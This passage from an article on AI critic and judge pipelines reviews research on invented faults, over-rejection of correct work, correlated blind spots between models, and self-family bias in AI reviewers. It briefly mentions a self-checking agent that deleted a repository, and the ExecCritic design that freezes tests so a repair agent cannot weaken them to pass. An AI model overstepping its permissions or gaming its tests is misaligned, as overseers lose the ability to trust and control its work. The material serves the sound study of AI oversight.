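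It writes: "Customers who watched the tutorial renewed 76% of the time, against 45% for the rest. The tutorial therefore raises renewals by 31 points. Making it compulsory would lift the overall rate from 57% to 76%."

A weak critique might read: "Correlation is not causation. There may be confounding factors, such as customer satisfaction or the season. The sample may not be representative, and the percentages should have a decimal place." The first objection is correct, but the critique cites nothing from the data and gives the producer no way to settle it. The producer could change "raises" to "may raise" and keep the recommendation. The complaint about decimal places is trivial.

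The three charges lead to something better. The search for ignored evidence turns up the breakdown by plan, which the answer never mentions. The inference needs the premise that, without the tutorial, both groups would have renewed at the same rate. The strongest rival explanation is that business customers watch more tutorials and also renew more often. If the tutorial works, there should be a gap within each plan, and if the rival is right, the gap should mostly disappear. Since all this concerns one fault, the critic reports one finding:

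| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Place | Second sentence |
| Claim | "The tutorial therefore raises renewals by 31 points" |
| Evidence | 80% of watchers were on the business plan, against 20% of the others. Business customers renewed at 85% whether they watched or not. The gap among personal customers was 5 points, with only 80 watchers, so it could be chance. |
| Severity | High, because the recommendation depends on this claim |
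| What would resolve it | Compare customers within each plan and remove the forecast. To measure the effect, show the tutorial to a random half of new customers. |

The producer revises: "Customers who watched the tutorial renewed more often (76% against 45%), but most of them were on the business plan, whose customers renew more often. Within the business plan, there was no difference. Within the personal plan, the difference was five points, which could be chance. These figures do not show that the tutorial raises renewals. A randomised trial would test whether it does."

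The revision rightly stops short of saying that the tutorial has no effect. That claim would also be unsupported, because the personal-plan figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 17. A critic that reviews the revised answer should report no fault and list what it checked: the totals, the comparison within plans and the wording of the conclusion.

### Trivial complaints

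Some objections are accurate but not worth acting on. Earlier versions of Rosset and colleagues' judge failed runs over minor points, such as an agent's unproven assumption that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The lead author added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Later, an AI agent that was editing the prompts automatically added a more concrete test, whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and a list of points the judge should always treat as trivial, such as approximate walking times. These additions corrected more than ten cases where the judge had failed a good run over a small issue. Rosset and colleagues found the concrete test more effective than an instruction to be reasonable about minor issues.

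The agent's most effective single change was to the code, which gave the judge the run's score on a checklist for the task. If the score was 95% or more, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. But these effects are hard to measure, because even with identical prompts the judge's agreement with people varied between 0.64 and 0.71 between tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the paper's main tests, the judge still failed about a third of the runs that people considered successful.

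Many trivial complaints start with a requirement the critic made up. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early checklist also asked for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but it scored 5 out of 6 and passed when the checklist was limited to what the user had asked for. Rosset and colleagues now have a model write the checklist from the task alone, before it sees the run. A critic's instructions can include a similar safeguard by telling the critic to quote the requirement that the answer breaks.

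Adding more rules eventually stops working. By the end, the prompts ran to about 1,800 lines, and the judge did not always apply the rules in them. The editing agent partly solved this by adding a required field in which the judge checked named rules before giving its verdict.

### Invented faults and quotas

A critic must be allowed to report no fault. If a producer is right 95 times in 100 and the critic has to return at least one finding per answer, it will object to the 95 correct answers as well as the 5 wrong ones, so the gate can't use the presence of an objection to tell them apart.

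Many published prompts push the critic toward finding faults. Yuan and colleagues instruct their reviewer to "actively refute and challenge" the reasoning and to assume that it may contain flaws. Their output format calls for error points, loopholes or risks, with no option to report that there are none. In one of the published examples the reviewer still confirmed a correct answer, so such a prompt does not always produce a false objection. Keramati and colleagues forbid their essay critic to discuss strengths, but describe their mathematics verifier as "cooperative but skeptical" because a mistaken verification is a failure too. Neither paper tests whether the wording affects accuracy.

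Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested prompt wording by giving six models 123 short passages of learners' English with three to seven errors each. Stating that a passage contained errors, instead of asking whether it did, made little difference. Only two models reported reliably more errors, by about 0.6 per passage. Stating a number had a much larger effect. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but they were too low under every prompt.

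In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and added five baseless ones, four of them about spaces before punctuation that, according to Yang, did not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported spacing errors in a different passage without being given a number, so the way the text was formatted may have caused these reports. Even so, GPT-4o still missed the other three real errors.

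Stating a low number of errors in the prompt suppresses findings instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in one passage when asked neutrally, but only two when told there were two, and the shorter list left out the obvious misspelling "intesively". The shorter lists were more accurate, though, and all six models scored better with the low number than with none on a measure that favours precision over completeness. Asking for "the three most serious faults" may therefore suit a reader with little time, but not a critic meant to catch everything. Every passage in the experiment contained errors, so the results don't show how these prompts affect a critic's findings on error-free text.

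Jin and Chen's experiment did include clean work. They asked each model for a bare verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict followed, if negative, by an explanation and a fix. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the models rejected these shares of correct programs:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
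| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught four more faulty programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. The models had to give the verdict first and justify it afterwards. The study did not test a mandate that asks for the evidence first and allows a rejection only if the evidence holds up, so this result is not an argument against that design. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

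An instruction to be strict can have an even larger effect. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, which were labeled sound or weak based on the scores expert reviewers gave the finished papers. With a standard prompt, the models rejected 26% of the weak proposals and 8% of the sound ones. When told to treat a proposal as weak unless it was clearly strong, they rejected 80% of the weak ones and 64% of the sound ones. The gap between the two rates went from 18 points to 16, so on average the models became stricter but no better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

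The averages combine opposite results. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 under the standard instruction but rejected every proposal under the strict one. Strictness helped Claude Opus 4.6, widening the gap from 25 to 39 points. A developer should therefore test a strict instruction on the model that will use it, with both correct and wrong answers.

Newer models seem to invent relatively few faults in scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 15 clean papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, with a panel judging their objections. The panel found fewer than 9% of each reviewer's astrophysics objections clearly false, except for two open-weight systems. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. For the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. The critic's instructions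 could reasonably require a full calculation for any mathematical finding.

The same study shows why a single error rate can mislead. On the machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's objections from 131 to 69 and its false objections from 12 to 9. The false share rose from 9% to 13%, even though readers would have had fewer objections to read and fewer false ones.

Some objections that a critic seems to invent are real faults that the test's designers didn't know about. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked 25 objections that had been scored as false alarms. None was a clear false alarm, and 22 identified a real error other than the planted one. Other invented objections come from gaps in the critic's knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* attributes 187 of 1,995 false findings to such gaps, and in 136 of those the critic had said that a feature or tool didn't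 exist. That count relies on an unvalidated keyword search, but an easy remedy is to have the critic look something up before claiming that it doesn't exist.

A mandate that takes account of these results might read:

> Decide whether the answer's conclusion holds. Check for ignored evidence, missing premises and better explanations. Report a fault only if you can quote the claim and show the evidence against it. For each fault, give its location, its severity and what would resolve it. Do not add requirements that are not in the task. There may be no faults, one or several. If you find none, say so and list what you checked. If you could not complete a check, say which one.

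### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Research on human groups suggests what to expect from a critic whose role is to object. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled experiments in which people made decisions using an expert's recommendation. Those who also received a devil's advocate's critique of the recommendation did better than those who received only the recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions.

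*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned critics with a person who sincerely disagreed with the group. Sincere dissent led group members to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. Nemeth has also argued that assigned dissent can entrench people in their original view, perhaps because they feel they have already considered the other side.

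The two results are compatible, because Schwenk compared against no critique and Nemeth against a sincere opponent. Schwenk's result carries over loosely to AI pipelines, because a critique can expose a bad assumption whoever wrote it. Nemeth's is harder to transfer, because part of the effect of sincere dissent probably comes from how people regard someone who takes a social risk to disagree, and a model takes no such risk. The experiments also measured how group members thought, whereas a pipeline needs a producer that corrects a specific fault.

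A producer that knows the critic has to object could reasonably discount its objections, including the correct ones. Allowing the critic to pass good work avoids this. The pipeline can also present the critic's findings to the producer as evidence to check, without mentioning an adversarial role.

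## Keeping the critic independent of the producer

Even with a well-written mandate, a critic will miss an error if it makes the same mistake as the producer. If both models treat a false theorem as true, the producer will use it in a proof and the critic will pass the proof. Developers can make a critic more independent in four ways, each addressing a different cause of missed errors.

| Kind of independence | What the developer does | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
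|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Starts the critic without the producer's conversation or the critic's own earlier reviews | Inherited assumptions, and growing used to a draft | The model has the same gaps in knowledge each time it runs |
| Different model | Uses another model as critic, preferably from another family | Errors peculiar to one model, and leniency towards familiar text | Most models share some errors |
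| Different information | Gives the critic sources, tests or tools that the producer did not have | Errors that come from missing or false input | The critic may ignore the new information |
| No power to edit | Lets the critic comment on the work but not change it | Changes that nobody reviews | The critic may not notice the error at all |

A critic can be independent of the producer in some ways but not others. Tanveer's reviewer had a fresh context and could not edit, but it was another instance of the producer's model and had no extra information.

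### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose the producer is wrong on 20% of cases and the critic misses 30% of errors. The critic then passes wrong answers in 6% of all cases (0.20 × 0.30). This calculation requires the critic's miss rate on this particular producer's errors. A developer who measures the rate on planted errors or other models' errors may get a figure that is too low. If the producer and critic share blind spots and the critic in fact misses 70% of the producer's errors, it passes wrong answers in 14% of all cases. Assuming the critic rejects no correct answers, about one in seven of the answers it passes is then wrong, rather than one in 14.

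Shared blind spots also limit what a second critic can add. One way to get a miss rate of 70% is for four sevenths of the producer's errors to lie in a blind spot where every critic misses them, while each critic independently misses 30% of the rest. If the gate stops an answer when any critic rejects it, these shares of all cases slip through:

| Number of critics | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
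|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 6% | 14% |
| Two | 1.8% | 12.2% |
| Any number | close to 0% | at least 11.4% |

The second critic removes more than two thirds of the remaining errors without the blind spot, but about an eighth with it. Either way, it adds false rejections and cost.

### How often models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Across another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

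Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random, because many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but only by about two percentage points in the first set of questions. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Using a critic from a different company may therefore reduce shared errors less than a developer would hope, especially if both models are accurate.

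The overlap matters most for a critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers, because it passes a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. It also underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on problems it had got wrong itself.

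Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

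If the two models actually agree in this sense on 94% of questions, the result is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance, so each model fails on 70% of the questions the other gets wrong. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

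Nine models then judged other models' written answers to hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to each other's, even when they came from different developers.

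Correlated errors also make panels of judges much less informative than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

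effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect a different reading of the labels, since half of the confusions on the 51 items came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, but such a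 habit is still a problem for a panel if every member has it.

These studies leave open why models fail together. In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) argues that they do so mainly because some questions are hard for every model. Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. After adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. In a newer panel of ten models, a small positive correlation remained across families, but the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them.

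Kohli also adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, while adjustments of Zinner's type normally estimate it from the models' own answers. A question that misleads nearly every model but is easy for people would therefore count as hard under Zinner's method and as a shared error under Kohli's.

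A critic may miss the producer's errors because the questions are hard or because the two models had similar training. If the producer errs on 20% of cases and the critic misses 70% of those errors, then errors go undetected in 14% of cases, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because switching to a different model of similar ability may do little for questions that are hard for all the models.

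Different models share only some of their errors, at least on some tasks. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, three models made 45 attempts at competition problems and got 11 wrong. Only two of the 11 errors were shared, meaning that different models reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. Eight came from sound approaches that hit a limit on output length. With so few errors, the true proportion of shared errors could be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

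### Preference for familiar work

A critic may also be too lenient towards writing that resembles its own. Several experiments from 2024 found that models rate their own output more highly than other models do. This finding is hard to interpret on its own, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. The study kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, to test, for example, whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. On this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for quality, length and style did not shrink the effect, and neither did adding human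 ratings for some of the pairs. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

Familiarity seems to account for much of a judge's preference for its own model family. On average, each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as other text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Answer order was a larger problem in the same experiment, with 55.4% of verdicts changing when the two answers swapped places. A critic that reviews a single answer avoids the order problem but not the preference for its own family.

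A preference of a few points in close comparisons doesn't necessarily mean a critic will miss that many more errors, because a good mandate requires it to check claims against evidence. The preference probably matters more where the mandate leaves room for taste, such as judging whether an explanation is clear enough or a fault is serious. The four model families in the experiment are also well behind current models.

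Something similar happens with scientific papers. In simulations by *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human-written ones. Human annotators who checked the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps did not share this preference. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 judgements (57%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33%). That difference could be chance, and these pairs were the most likely to show a disagreement between the annotators and the AI reviewers.

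### ProofCouncil: the same model in both roles

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for solving open problems in mathematics in which the critic has a fresh context but uses the same model as the producer. The producer, called the author, and the critic are both GPT-5.5-Pro, an OpenAI model, and both can run code and search the web. The author keeps three files: the proof, a set of research notes and a bibliography. The critic reads them and reports gaps and errors, and the author revises. The author can also ask questions of a council of three models, which answer without seeing one another's replies, or of an agent with mathematical software.

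The critic normally keeps its history so it can follow how the author has dealt with its objections. Every three rounds, the system replaces it with a fresh critic that has no history. When a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh critic also reviews it. The system counts the problem as solved only if the fresh critic accepts the proof too and the author has marked it as ready.

In 2026 ProofCouncil entered the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems that had no published solutions. Systems had 24 hours and no human help. Expert referees judged six of its solutions correct, with at most minor revisions needed. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for P6 because OpenAI's service kept timing out, so Schmitt and colleagues analyse the other nine problems.

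Its solution to P10 was incomplete, and the referees asked for major revisions. During the run, the critic that kept its history had accepted drafts at seven iterations, and fresh critics rejected all seven. Both kinds of critic used the same model, so the difference must come from the history or from chance. If fresh critics had a 50% chance of accepting each draft, they would reject all seven less than 1% of the time, although the drafts were probably similar, which makes seven rejections more likely. A likely explanation is that a critic with a history checks whether the author has answered its earlier objections, while a fresh critic has to judge whether the proof works. Schmitt and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and P10 is a single problem.

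The second review also makes the gate stricter, whatever the reason for the disagreement, because it applies only to drafts that one critic has already accepted. On P3 the critics rejected every version, but ProofCouncil submitted a solution anyway, and the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. A pipeline that withheld rejected work would have solved five problems instead of six.

The opposite happened on P8, where a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks or make the model look up a reference that it assumes is sound.

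A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four of the nine problems, at about $12 per problem attempted. ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem attempted, or roughly $1,500 more for each extra problem solved. The two extra solutions can't be attributed to the critic alone, because ProofCouncil also had the council, the mathematical software and many more attempts. ProofCouncil also wasn't designed to be cheap.

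A developer can copy ProofCouncil's arrangement of critics without the rest of its system. A critic with a history is useful during revision, because a fresh one may raise points that the author has already settled. A fresh critic should decide whether to accept the work, ideally without seeing the author's working notes, which can carry over the author's assumptions. ProofCouncil's fresh critics did receive those notes.

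### When both misread the question

ProofCouncil's remaining weakness is that the author and the critic can misread the question in the same way. Schmitt and colleagues also ran the system on 30 open problems from researchers, who had given feedback on 21 of the results when the paper was written. Five were complete solutions, two looked promising but needed checking, eight made useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but achieved little. In the other two, ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the researcher meant.

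None of the researchers reported a false proof of the right problem, so the critics may have been fairly good at checking the mathematics. In those two cases, they were checking valid proofs of the wrong problem, and even a perfect check would have found no error. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that someone who knows the intended meaning has to catch this kind of error. They had tried to prevent it by having GPT-5.5-Pro screen each problem for clarity and by editing unclear ones with the researcher. But the same model is unlikely to flag a statement that seems clear to it under the wrong reading.

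A partial remedy is to have the critic write down what the task requires before it reads the answer, much as Rosset and colleagues have a model write a checklist before it sees the run. This keeps the answer from influencing how the critic interprets the task. It won't help if the critic would have misread the task anyway, and a second model may well misread it the same way if that reading is the more common one.

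Asking the person who set the task is more reliable. The producer could restate the problem in one or two sentences, including any special cases it plans to exclude, and the person could confirm or correct this before the main work begins. The producer could also ask when an answer turns out to be suspiciously easy. ProofCouncil's software library already lets a person answer the author's questions during a run, so this check would fit into the existing workflow, although FirstProof's rules did not allow it.

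### The same model with different information

Schmitt and colleagues returned to the P8 failure and gave GPT-5.5-Pro more information in stages. With only the submitted proof, the model identified part of the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After it saw the human solution, it recommended major revisions and called the missing part substantial. After it saw the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof and no support in the references. The final step is weak evidence because the model may have just accepted what the referees wrote. The change after the human solution is more interesting because it suggests that the model could judge the size of the gap once it had something to compare the proof with.

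Shared information can also mislead a whole group of models at once. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (December 2026) reported that nine AI systems adjudicated a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. All nine recommended accepting it after reading AI-written reviews, but a majority agreed with the conference when they read the original human reviews instead.

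*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of 1,404 submissions to six conferences by eight models from different families. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. Together, the eight models were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

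The unanimous acceptance was an extreme case of a general pattern. According to Newsroom America, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The human reviews had an advantage because the conference had used them to reach its decision. That decision may also have been wrong, and the study's main count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit the AI reviewers for faults that only they noticed. Even so, the same adjudicators read both sets of reviews, so the reviews must account for most of the difference. Adding adjudicators would not have helped with a fault that none of the reviews mentioned.

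Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Letting the reviewers read one another's work brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A pipeline with several critics should therefore collect every critic's findings before any critic sees another's.

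Other studies of peer review also find that AI reviewers resemble one another. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored higher overall than those of each paper's best human reviewer, but the overlap between different AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between different human reviewers. A second AI critic therefore adds fairly little, even when the first is very useful.

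Evidence that varying the input helps is still thin. In Zinner's follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), eight models tried to repair corrupted records, working either from the same corrupted version or from versions drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost the same, at 59.9% with a shared version and 59.2% with separate ones, but all eight failed together on 7.0% of items with the shared version and 4.6% with separate ones. The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. Zinner had also predicted in an earlier paper that varying the evidence would work better than replacing one of the models, but replacing a model worked better in both of that paper's tests.

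A critic should get information that helps it find the producer's likely errors. Giving it different documents from the producer's is not enough, because they may not include the one that would reveal the error. A critic of a literature summary needs the original articles, because the producer's notes will contain the producer's misreadings. A critic of a program could get the user's request and write its own tests before it sees the producer's.

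### No power to edit

A critic that can edit the work becomes a second producer. If it rewrites a faulty step in a proof, nobody has reviewed the new step, and if it then decides whether to accept the proof, it is judging its own work. The pipeline may also lose the finding, because correcting the step without reporting the error leaves no objection for the producer to answer or for a person to read later. In ProofCouncil, only the author changes the files, and the Jules critic also leaves every fix to the producer.

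Separating the roles also lets the producer reject a mistaken objection, as it usually did in Tanveer's experiment. The producer would lose that chance if the critic replaced the answers itself. None of these studies compares the same critic with and without permission to edit, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The restriction should apply to the critic's permissions as well as its instructions. An agent can change files by accident while running a test, as when the self-checking agent in Zhang and colleagues' study deleted a repository. A critic that needs to run code can work in a disposable copy, with read-only access to the original. The critic can still suggest a correction in its finding, as long as the producer decides whether to use it and a fresh critic reviews the result.

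Another round of revision may not be worthwhile for trivial faults such as a misspelled word. A separate agent can correct these, provided the pipeline treats it as a producer and sends its changes through the same gate.

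## Giving the critic something to check against

A critic that sees only the producer's text can catch errors within that text, such as a sum that doesn't add up or two statements that contradict each other. But unless it already has the answer, it can't tell whether a program crashes, whether a cited article exists or whether a melting point is right.

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) explains this limit in terms of information. A model that rereads its own output learns nothing about the correct answer beyond what its training and the prompt supplied. Running the program or opening the article adds new information. A critic built on another model brings some different knowledge, but it still can't observe what the program does.

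The check also has to be able to detect the fault. A linter, which inspects code without running it, misses most errors in behaviour. In one of Li and Shi's tests, a model looked at screenshots of 15 academic figures and rated 14 perfect. A tool that measured the position of every element found layout faults in 12. The screenshots cut off some of the overflowing content, and some overlaps were too small for the model to see.

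### Turning an objection into a test

A critic should try to restate each objection as a test that could prove the objection wrong.

| Objection | Test | The objection holds if |
|---|---|---|
| The program mishandles empty input | Run it on an empty list | It crashes or gives the wrong result |
| The source does not support the claim | Open the source and look for the passage | The passage is missing or disagrees |
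| The total is wrong | Recompute it from the original figures | The two totals differ |
| The value is wrong | Look it up in a reference database | The values differ by more than a set tolerance |
| The general rule is false | Find one case that meets every condition | The rule fails in that case |

Running code helps only if the test checks for the right behaviour. Suppose a bug occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this may make the wrong fix and test it only on non-empty lists, so the test passes and the bug remains. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a separate agent write the test from the bug report and the old code, without seeing the fix. The test must fail on the old code. The system then freezes the test so that the agent repairing the code can't weaken it to make it pass.

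The quality of the tests decided whether they helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the repair agent fixed 61.2% with no tests. It fixed 57.3% with tests written by its own base model, a mid-sized Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. The base model often wrote tests that checked for the wrong behavior. Only 22.2% of the bugs got a test from it that failed on the old code and passed on the correct fix. Tao, Peng and colleagues let the repair agent submit a fix that fails the test, in case the test is wrong.

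The usual mistake with a counterexample is to choose a case the claim doesn't cover. For example, the earlier claim was that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number from zero upwards. Substituting n = −41 gives 1,681, which is not prime, but the objection fails because the claim doesn't cover negative numbers. In *MECA* (2026), a system that writes mathematical conjectures, the refuting agent has to give a specific case, verify that it meets every assumption and show by calculation that the conclusion fails. The judge in *Maestro* (2026), which develops computer-checked proofs, is stricter. It accepts a refutation only if proof software has checked it, rejects invalid counterexamples and marks everything else inconclusive.

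Someone other than the critic should rerun the test. *EULER* (2026) requires this for counterexamples to living authors' claims, and the independent program or mathematician must recompute the result without reading the first agent's assessment. A test that breaks for technical reasons neither supports nor refutes the objection. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one author rechecked 177 verdicts by the checking software and agreed with 173. But several of the rejected counterexamples were mathematically right and failed only because the code called a function by the wrong name. The critic should fix such a test and run it again before dropping the objection.

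### Supplying the missing fact

A critic that looks up a value can give the producer the correct answer as well as flag the error. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, using four models and 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. Mistakes were concentrated on obscure substances. The models got no molecular formulas wrong for well-known compounds, but got 58% wrong for recent ones.

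The checker is ordinary software, not a language model. It extracts each claim it can recognise, such as a formula, and compares it with a scientific database. If the two differ, the checker gives the model the database value and prompts it to correct the claim. This cut the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%.

When the checker flagged an error and supplied the reference value, the models corrected it 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of claim. The share of errors that the checker caught varied much more, from 19% to 94%, and this limited how much the models could improve. The models initially got 22% of formulas wrong. The checker caught 82% of those errors and the models repaired 97% of the ones it caught, which should leave about 4.5% of formulas wrong. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, the models started with 31% of values wrong and the checker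 caught only 19% of the errors. Even perfect repair would have left about 25% of the values wrong, close to the actual figure of 24%.

Polat and colleagues then added a second detector for formation energies, which flagged a value when eight attempts by the same model disagreed. This raised the share of errors caught to about 94%, but the detector couldn't supply a reference value. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after another attempt, and overall accuracy did not improve. The 46% isn't directly comparable with the 80% to 97%, because the second detector handled only cases that the database check had missed, and it also flagged many correct values, including 94% of them for Claude Sonnet 5. Still, a model that never learned a value can do little after a warning except guess again. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without tools was worse. On formation energies, it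 fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong.

The checker missed some errors because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the checker could not read. Half of the formulas were wrong both before and after the check. Developers should count the claims that the checker could not read separately from the claims that passed.

The check also has to cover the part of the answer that matters. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, correcting only the formulas and energies did not improve accuracy, which was 83% before and 80% after, a difference that could be chance. Accuracy rose to 90% when the checker also recomputed the final quantity, although nearly all of that gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B.

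### What one bit of failure news buys

Software rarely has a database of right answers, and the producer may learn from a failed test only that something is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much such limited feedback helps. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one, and hidden tests grade every step. On average, agents working alone ended 51% of chains with code that passed every test.

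In a second run, an agent that failed a request received only a message that verification had failed, and got one round to repair the code. Average completion rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point.

Cuadron and Gupta then compared repeating the bare message with naming the failing tests once:

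| Failed requests repaired | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, one round | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Bare message, up to two rounds | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Bare message, up to three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare message, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Failing tests named, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without naming them. A repeated rejection rules out the latest attempt, but the agent searches again with the same understanding of the request. A name such as "test_serialize_dict_with_name" points to the faulty behaviour. In a version where each repair began in a fresh conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures when it knew the test names, compared with 28.8% after four messages without them. With the names, it also changed more code and broke a test that had to keep passing in 12.0%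 of rounds, compared with 7.2% of rounds with a single message that didn't name the tests.

These messages came from hidden tests, so they were always right unless the experimenters deliberately made them wrong. When the experimenters had one in ten correct submissions rejected, completion fell by at most two points. Rejecting half of correct submissions eliminated most of the gain.

The same models were poor substitutes for the hidden tests. Each judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and on average they were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models could write and run their own tests, and did so in at least 94% of reviews. But even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs.

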